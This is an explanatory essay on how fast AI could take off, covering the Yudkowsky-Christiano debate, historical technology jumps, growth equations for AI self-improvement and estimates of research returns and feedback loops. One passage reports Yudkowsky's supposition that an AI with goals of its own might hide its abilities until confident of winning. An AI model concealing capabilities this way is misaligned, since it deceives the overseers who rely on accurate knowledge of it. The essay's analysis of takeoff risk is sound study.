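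Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones and grows if it produces 1.001. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* objects that nothing in AI corresponds to the neutrons that a reactor loses, so any AI that can keep finding improvements will get better, however slowly. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that, at 1.001 per generation, doubling takes almost 700 generations. A reactor can get through these quickly, but if each generation of AI took a month, doubling would take nearly sixty years. Crossing the threshold would cause a sudden change only if the ratio then kept rising to well above one.

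His favorite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The brain grew about fourfold in the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again in the step to humans. The first step changed little in the world, while the second eventually led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. The step to humans took about seven million years, a little over 1 percent of the time since complex animals became widespread. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 would be about a year.

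Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science. Chimpanzees gain little from being slightly better at it, so a simple change that would make them much better could go undiscovered for a very long time. AI companies earn money from useful abilities and look for them constantly, so they should find such changes early, while their systems are still weak. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies would forget to do so.

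Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still found a brain general enough to design a nuclear power plant, even though it was selecting for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. A small change in design can therefore bring a huge range of abilities, whatever the designer was aiming for. The human brain is good evidence that such designs exist, but it doesn't show that AI developers will find one before their weaker systems start changing the economy.

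Even if AI improved smoothly, Yudkowsky didn't expect the economy to show it, and he and Christiano spent much of their exchange on this point. Yudkowsky said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay afterwards came from getting permission to sell it. Similarly, the company that ended the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car but do so a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He expected world output to stay close to its usual path until a superintelligence no longer needed anyone's approval. An AI with goals of its own might also hide its abilities until it was confident of winning. Christiano thought it improbable that every country would refuse the benefits, since AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

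### How often does technology jump?

Both men relied on a few chosen examples, so a broader count would help. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a measure for each, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and gathered historical data. They then compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted.

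AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from any plausible continuation of it.

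The group examined 38 trends and found 63 events that put at least one trend ten or more years ahead. Only ten of these events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
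| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
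| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of this kind. AI Impacts mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimated that perhaps four of the 50, or 8 percent, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. Large jumps are uncommon, but they happen often enough that nobody can rule one out for AI from history alone.

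The causes of past technological jumps give some support to each side. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how steady progress can produce a jump when a new technology passes a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But airplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Yudkowsky had this pattern in mind, although someone who followed the speed and range of airplanes could have seen the jump coming.

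The kinds of trend that jumped support Christiano's side. Trends in features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Some record-breakers were impractical. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. A jump in one feature is easier to achieve than a jump in overall usefulness, which Christiano expects companies to improve steadily.

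Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

The study also can't settle whether a takeoff would be hard, because the size of a jump depends on which trend the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate. But the growth of warships had been accelerating, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that accelerating trend. An intelligence explosion that accelerated smoothly might likewise contain no large jump and still be over in months.

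### What has happened since the debates

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events since 2015 had gone further from Hanson's expectations than even Yudkowsky had predicted. Hanson had expected progress in many separate specialties, but language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could write, translate and program after one general course of training. This counts against Hanson's view, but it does not support Yudkowsky's idea of a small project with a secret insight, because much of the improvement came from scaling, or training larger networks on more data with more compute. Scaling is expensive, and competitors can see that it works.

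Whether scaling produced sudden changes depends on the measure, because text prediction improved smoothly while particular abilities appeared unexpectedly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes a discussion in which one reader showed that successive GPT models had mostly continued an older trend in how well programs predict a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have told from this trend when a model would become useful, or for what. Christiano offered to forecast jobs, revenue or any other measure that Yudkowsky considered important, and he expected those to rise gradually too.

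The market for programming tools was a fair test of Christiano's view. In 2021 he thought OpenAI's first Codex model was still useless in practice, and he predicted a series of slightly better coding assistants whose revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. He also expected AI investment to reach trillions of dollars before the most extreme changes, which Yudkowsky said his own model "pretty darn prohibited". Coding assistants did improve step by step and became a large business. Benjamin Todd's spring 2026 article *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Christiano was right that AI would become commercially important well before superintelligence, though AI revenue has grown much faster than a yearly doubling. His economic test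 remains undecided, because world output has not yet come close to doubling in four years.

He was less accurate about whether leads would last. He expected the chip designer Nvidia to lose ground to other AI-related companies as rivals caught up, but it later became the most valuable company in the world.

AI developers have had only short leads over their competitors. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best models that the leading companies sell. These companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the actual gap is somewhat larger. This looks more like Hanson's world, in which information leaks and competitors copy each other, than one in which a single project is far ahead of everyone.

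But a lead of a few months is small only while progress is fairly slow. If an ability doubles once a year, a developer four months ahead has an advantage of about 26 percent. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's ability sixteen times as great as its rival's. A fast takeoff could therefore turn today's narrow leads into very large ones, unless the other developers accelerated just as soon.

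In April 2026 some analysts thought they saw a break in the trend. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after its previous top model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By that measure, Mythos Preview gained about six months' worth of progress in two. Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model it took as the start of the faster trend.

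Todd gives several reasons for caution. Outside analysts who converted the result to the public version of the index found Mythos Preview roughly on trend, but they used Anthropic's own figures, so their estimate was not an independent test. Todd had also heard that Anthropic set its scale using the wrong version of an older model. Such a mistake would distort comparisons with other companies' models, but it would not by itself create a jump between two of Anthropic's. Anthropic's version of the index probably also includes more programming and long practical tasks than the public version, and Todd considers these more relevant to whether AI can automate AI research.

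Even if the jump was real, it may not have begun a lasting acceleration. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have just caught up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company cannot increase the size of its training runs that much every two months. Todd finds these explanations more plausible than the idea that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers several times faster. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

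AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years ahead of schedule it arrives, and requires ten years for even a moderate one. Mythos Preview was about four months ahead. That standard may be too strict for a field that changes this quickly, since an AI that arrived only two years early could leave governments and competitors very little time to respond.

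## What kind of growth would self-improvement produce?

Once AI does much of the research on AI, progress could speed up, hold a steady pace or slow down, depending on how much each gain contributes to the next. One short equation covers all three outcomes. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that if A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. Suppose that the speed at which A grows depends on how large A already is:

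growth of A per year = k × A^m

Here k sets the starting speed, and m is the growth exponent. If m is exactly 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If m is below 1, A keeps rising but the percentage falls. If m is above 1, the percentage rises along with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With A starting at 1 and k equal to 1 per year, the three cases look like this:

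| Growth exponent | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 8,100 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | 10 billion |

In the last row, A goes to infinity after ten years. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), gives a general rule: if the exponent is (n + 1)/n, A reaches infinity after n years. That takes a century with an exponent of 1.01 and one year with an exponent of 2. After one year, though, the three rows are still close together. Someone who measured a rise to 2.9 instead of 2.7 could easily attribute the difference to measurement error.

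*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three cases but reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition in which AI progress speeds up without any extra people or chips. Such an acceleration may not last, because the exponent can change as AI improves.

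### Crowded researchers and harder ideas

The exponent can come from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, as Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor, δ is a constant for its productivity, and λ and β stand for two things that hold research back.

λ measures crowding. People who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a value of 0.6. Twice as many researchers then make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it only 63 times as fast.

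β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, each doubling of A takes 1.4 times as long as the one before.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. Jones attributed the steady progress of real economies to continued population growth. If the number of researchers grows steadily, A eventually doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to software research.

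Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labor is then the available compute, C, multiplied by A, since more efficient AI means more AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

growth of A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. When A doubles, twice as many AI researchers can run, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder, which divides the pace of percentage gains by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

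The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, the growth exponent is 1.1, and each doubling of A is about 7 percent shorter than the last. If λ and β were both a tenth as large, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would be less than 1 percent shorter.

This model assumes that the only compute AI researchers need is the compute they run on. Davidson and Houlden add the compute needed for experiments as a separate input, which weakens the effect of extra labor. The only improvement the model counts is running copies of the same AI with less compute. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

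### How long would a thousandfold gain take?

For comparison with a thousandfold gain, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at basic text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is close to one e-fold (a multiplication by about 2.72) a year. Davidson and Houlden also count improvements made after the main training run, and assume that training efficiency doubles every six months, or about 1.4 e-folds a year.

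Take one e-fold a year as the starting rate and set β at 0.5. Adding up the time that each small gain takes gives a formula for the whole thousandfold rise:

years = (1 − 1000^(β−λ)) ÷ ((λ − β) × starting rate)

If λ is 0.6, then 1000^(−0.1) is 0.501, and the answer is 0.499 ÷ 0.1, or about 5.0 years. If λ equals β, the formula divides by zero, but growth is then exponential and the answer is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9 years. In the last column below, growth starts eight times as fast.

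| | Starting at 1 e-fold a year | Starting at 8 e-folds a year |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 (accelerating) | 5.0 years | 0.6 years |
| λ = 0.5, r = 1 (exponential) | 6.9 years | 0.9 years |
| λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 (slowing) | 10.0 years | 1.2 years |

The initial speed-up matters more here than whether r is above or below the threshold. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 halves the time, while starting eight times as fast cuts it to an eighth. Acceleration has little effect because it builds up slowly. By the time A has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has only doubled in the top row and halved in the bottom row.

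Davidson and Houlden's central guess for the initial speed-up is 8, within a range of 2 to 32. They imagine replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. In their model, which includes compute for experiments, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast helps more, making progress 5.5 times as fast, because it doesn't add researchers who get in each other's way. Together these give a speed-up of about 15. They chose the lower figure of 8 partly because weaker AI might already have made the easiest improvements.

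The threshold matters more if r is far from 1. Without crowding, λ would be 1 and r would be 2. The thousandfold gain would then take 1.9 years from the ordinary start, or about three months from the faster one.

Whether progress accelerates or slows also matters more for larger gains. From the ordinary start, a billionfold gain takes 8.7 years in the accelerating case and 69 in the slowing one, about the same difference an eightfold speed-up would make. But efficiency may not be able to rise that far. Davidson and Houlden assume that it has a limit, and they lower r a little with each doubling of efficiency so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress in their simulations can therefore accelerate at first and slow down later.

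### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation above, any growth faster than exponential leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord points out that this is a result of using a power of A, which is convenient but only one of many possibilities. One alternative is

growth of A per year = A × log A

The growth rate, in e-folds per year, now equals the logarithm of A, so successive e-folds take roughly a year, half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year. They keep getting shorter, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity. With an exponent above 1, each e-fold takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so the total time is finite.

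This growth is still enormous. If log A starts at 1, A passes 500 million after three years and has 65 digits after five. Moravec had found the same pattern in 2003, and had also found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

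AI research could follow this pattern if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to A and each benefited slightly from having more colleagues. But crowding and harder ideas have the opposite effect, and a small change in either could push growth out of this narrow range. Ord says this possibility would barely be worth mentioning if research were continuous, but it becomes much more likely once the equations allow for research that proceeds in rounds.

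### Research in rounds

The equations so far assume that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, a developer has to find better methods and train a model with them before that model can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 meters away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. Those steps are too short to matter much, but rounds of AI research can last months or years.

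With a growth exponent of 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If A instead rises by A² at the end of each round, starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Every value is finite, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before then, which requires the rounds to keep getting shorter.

Chalmers gives the example of computers that speed up their own designers, an idea that Ord traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. The first doubling in speed takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings would take only 4 years (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...).

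*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used a somewhat different model that also included money. In it, the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two once AI had doubled the size of the computer-science community. If $10 million was spent each year, starting when machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, the model reached infinity after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortened this to 4.6 years, and a tenth of it lengthened it to 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually show where equations stop being valid, and he instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

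*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) shows how much the predicted growth depends on how new knowledge affects computers. If computers make the discoveries and every discovery multiplies their speed, speed reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought this "surely too optimistic", because many discoveries make earlier ones obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge and again reaches infinity in a finite time.

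Ord proves a theorem that gives the exact condition. When research proceeds in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together without end, have a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, have no upper limit.

The theorem holds because a singularity requires A to pass every finite level by some date. If the rounds' total length is infinite, only finitely many finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. If the gains have an upper limit, A can't pass it even after infinitely many rounds. If the total length is finite and the gains have no upper limit, infinitely many rounds finish by some date and carry A past every finite level.

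Generation time has to shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on eventually last less than a second but together take forever, whereas rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on are all over within two years. The gains do not have to grow for A to increase without limit. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

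Ord compares two processes to show how sharp this condition is. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth lasting 1/n^1.01 years, but it adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity. Yet if A starts at 1 in both, then after four rounds, or slightly more than two years, it has 620 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore almost no guide to how fast it grows over the period that people would live through.

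For the same reason, rising growth rates alone are not enough to identify a coming singularity. If AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on, growth would be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. After twelve months, capability would still have risen about 310-fold.

### How short could a round get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time could shrink indefinitely. Developing the next technology for printing chips takes decades. The quickest improvements, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions, cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out soon if everything else stayed the same.

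A training run for a leading model took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If no round in Solomonoff's series could be shorter than that, the fourth doubling and every later one would take three months. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. Growth from then on would be exponential but still fast, with speed multiplying by 16 every year.

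Training runs could get shorter, however. A developer that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model, or train an equally good one in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because one doubling would go into shortening the run. This slows the acceleration by only about 20 percent. Retraining slows the most dramatic scenarios most. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, it raises the number to two. The estimate assumes that developers can spread a run over enough chips to finish it sooner.

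Forethought also simulated a more abrupt start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long and progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, AI capability went to infinity after about 5 months if improvements took effect at once, 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and about 16 months if it lasted 100 days. Forethought concludes that less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs shorten beforehand or improvements that need no full retraining, such as better tools and more efficient ways to run the model, contribute a lot.

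Testing can also limit how short a round gets. If developers want to watch a model work for two weeks before relying on it, faster training will not shorten those two weeks. The table below shows how much AI would have to improve in each round to become a thousand times more efficient within a year, if the rounds did not overlap.

| Length of a round | Rounds per year | Gain needed in each round |
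|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 460 percent |
| 1 month | 12 | 78 percent |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 30 percent |
| 1 week | 52 | 14 percent |

A takeoff within days would require either rounds of self-improvement that last hours or a few extraordinary gains. A takeoff over most of a year could happen with rounds of several weeks, but the gains would have to be large and continue throughout.

Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. At first, AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth might be exponential again but at a much higher rate, and eventually it would level off. Developers can directly measure the length of each round, called the generation time, so he suggests that governments could require AI companies to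 report it.

### Why a hard takeoff needs no singularity

Even if some measure of AI went to infinity, the AI would not necessarily be superintelligent. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system is 100 percent reliable at its tasks. The same applies to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organization METR of how long a task AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kind of task measured, but it could still be bad at learning new skills or inventing anything.

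The same progress can also look fast or slow depending on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A skeptical post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy center at Princeton, uses a comparison with chess to argue that machine intelligence might grow barely faster than linearly, but that conclusion depends on the scale. Ord notes that switching to a logarithm never removes a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. But it can make faster-than-exponential growth look much slower.

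A hard takeoff doesn't require growth to be faster than exponential, let alone infinite. Ord writes that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, even though the shape of the curve stayed the same. In the worked example, a thousandfold gain takes about two months with r at 1.2 and less than four months with r at 0.8 if progress starts 32 times as fast, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Since a single training run took about three months in early 2025, gains this fast would be possible only if runs became much shorter or most of the gains came from changes that didn't need a new run.

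## Do better AI researchers outrun the growing difficulty of the research?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how quickly research gets harder. Their best-known example is the computer chip, for which research effort rose eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad cited this increase against Bostrom. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that steady growth has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

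Ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an intelligence explosion, as long as r, the number of times a technology's performance doubles when research effort doubles, stays above 1. The eighteenfold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times over the same period, so r was about 5. Chip progress still did not explode, because better chips did not automatically supply more chip designers, and companies had to hire them. Doubling the efficiency of AI software, however, lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers.

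### Estimating r for AI software

*Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes a way to estimate r for software by starting with a wide range of possible values and narrowing it using records of how research effort and performance grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty ranges were very wide and included values below 1.

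Ho and Whitfill also calculated r more directly for one company, OpenAI. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute made up about two-thirds of the cost of research, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. Research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of the efficiency growth by the logarithm of the effort growth gives an r of about 0.95, just below the threshold.

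The result depends heavily on the efficiency figure. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much AI improved beyond what extra training compute would explain. This has become harder since 2024 because companies have published little about the compute behind their newer models.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of the yearly gain. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold gain for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the gain rises with scale, from 1.5-fold for small models to 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimated a tenfold one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) compared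 models' scores on many tests and estimated a gain of about sixfold.

The table below keeps Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's research effort and changes only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 0.95 | 0.32 |
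| 3.5-fold (all training) | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 6-fold (many tests combined) | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| 10-fold (all training) | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last column applies Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for a software-only explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for experiments doesn't. If labor accounts for only a third of research effort, r falls to a third of its previous value. This lowers every value in the table to less than 1, and Ho and Whitfill report that it does the same to their estimates from published papers. The size of the correction is disputed, because nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

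### How much progress could fit into one year?

Davidson and Houlden use similar historical data but expect a higher r, between 0.4 and 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They reduce the historical estimate because experiments need compute, then adjust it again because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. Ho and Whitfill agree that the gain in intelligence could matter a great deal, since an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. But they see very little evidence on whether a researcher who is twice as smart is worth two ordinary ones or many more.

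At the median r, progress accelerates only slightly. With the model's other settings at their central values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 3 percent less time than the one before. At the top of r's range, each doubling takes 14 percent less time, and at the bottom it takes 37 percent more. After ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, the next doubling would take about 71 percent as long as the first at the median r, 22 percent at the top of the range and 23 times as long at the bottom. These figures leave out the full model's limit on software efficiency.

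The initial speed-up is also uncertain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that progress would be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of just five AI researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would be, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. That implies a tenfold speed-up in software progress, because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. But when the researchers estimated each cause of the speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their answers implied that software progress would be 28 times as fast.

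Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected to make progress 40 percent more slowly if they had a tenth of the compute. *AI 2027* combined this estimate with other assumptions to get a 21-fold speed-up in software progress.

How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million to ten million billion) after full automation. About four of those orders of magnitude would make AI training as efficient as human learning, if the first fully automated system took 10^28 operations to train. The rest would come from better data and from learning algorithms better than the brain's, and they say this part involves a fair amount of guesswork.

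They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges, and obtained these chances:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress separate GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Because the model holds compute fixed, matching that gain would take six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a completely new approach to AI. *AI 2027*'s median scenario was faster than about 80 percent of their simulated explosions.

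Only one of the three main inputs, r, starts from measured growth rates, and it also includes adjustments based on judgment. The speed-up is based mostly on researchers' opinions, and the limit mostly on guesses. The model also assumes that nobody pauses to check that new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden call it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact percentages. The 60 percent is not a measured probability, but the model does show that a year of very fast progress doesn't depend on extreme assumptions.

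### How strong is the feedback loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues start from today's AI instead of an imagined system that has taken over all the research. They ask whether a gain in efficiency improves AI enough to produce another gain at least as large. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three factors:

- **The return to research** is how far efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises, which is another name for r. They assume that both have been tripling every year, so this factor is 1.
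- **The effect of efficiency on ability** is about 6.5. If efficiency rises 2.72-fold (one e-fold), the score rises by about 6.5 points. They take this figure from the effect of extra training compute, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way.
- **The effect of ability on research** is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. They found almost no direct evidence for this factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

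The product of the three factors reaches 1 if the last is about 0.15, meaning that each point makes research about 15 percent more productive. Over 6.5 points, gains of that size would multiply research effort by roughly as much as efficiency had risen. The loop would then sustain itself, and any larger gains would make progress speed up.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop has about 56 percent of the required strength.

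A feedback loop too weak to cause runaway progress can still amplify gains. If each gain leads to another 56 percent as large, the total is about 2.3 times the original gain. Extra human researchers would therefore have more than twice the long-run effect they would have without AI's help.

The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose AI made Anthropic's staff only 1.4 times as productive over the first 10 points, and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last 6. The recent gain would then be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold even though the average is below it.

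The comparison, like r, depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead of threefold, and research effort still tripled, the loop would have 92 percent of the required strength. With tenfold growth it would have 118 percent, which is already enough. But research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year while efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would halve and the loop would need gains of about 30 percent per point.

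The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips help build better AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Progress could therefore speed up even if the software loop stayed below the threshold, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

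### Why Naam finds a weaker loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites the same model but concludes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with 1.8 times as strong by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Different inputs to the model can produce this gap. The most doubtful input is the fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

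Research also depends on compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labor for one-third, making people four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The table below shows how much stronger the loop would have to be under each assumption if the model's other numbers stayed the same.

| Gain in people's productivity | If research effort rises just as much | If labor is a third of research effort |
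|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 2-fold | 3.6 times | 11 times |
| 1.4-fold | 7 times | 22 times |

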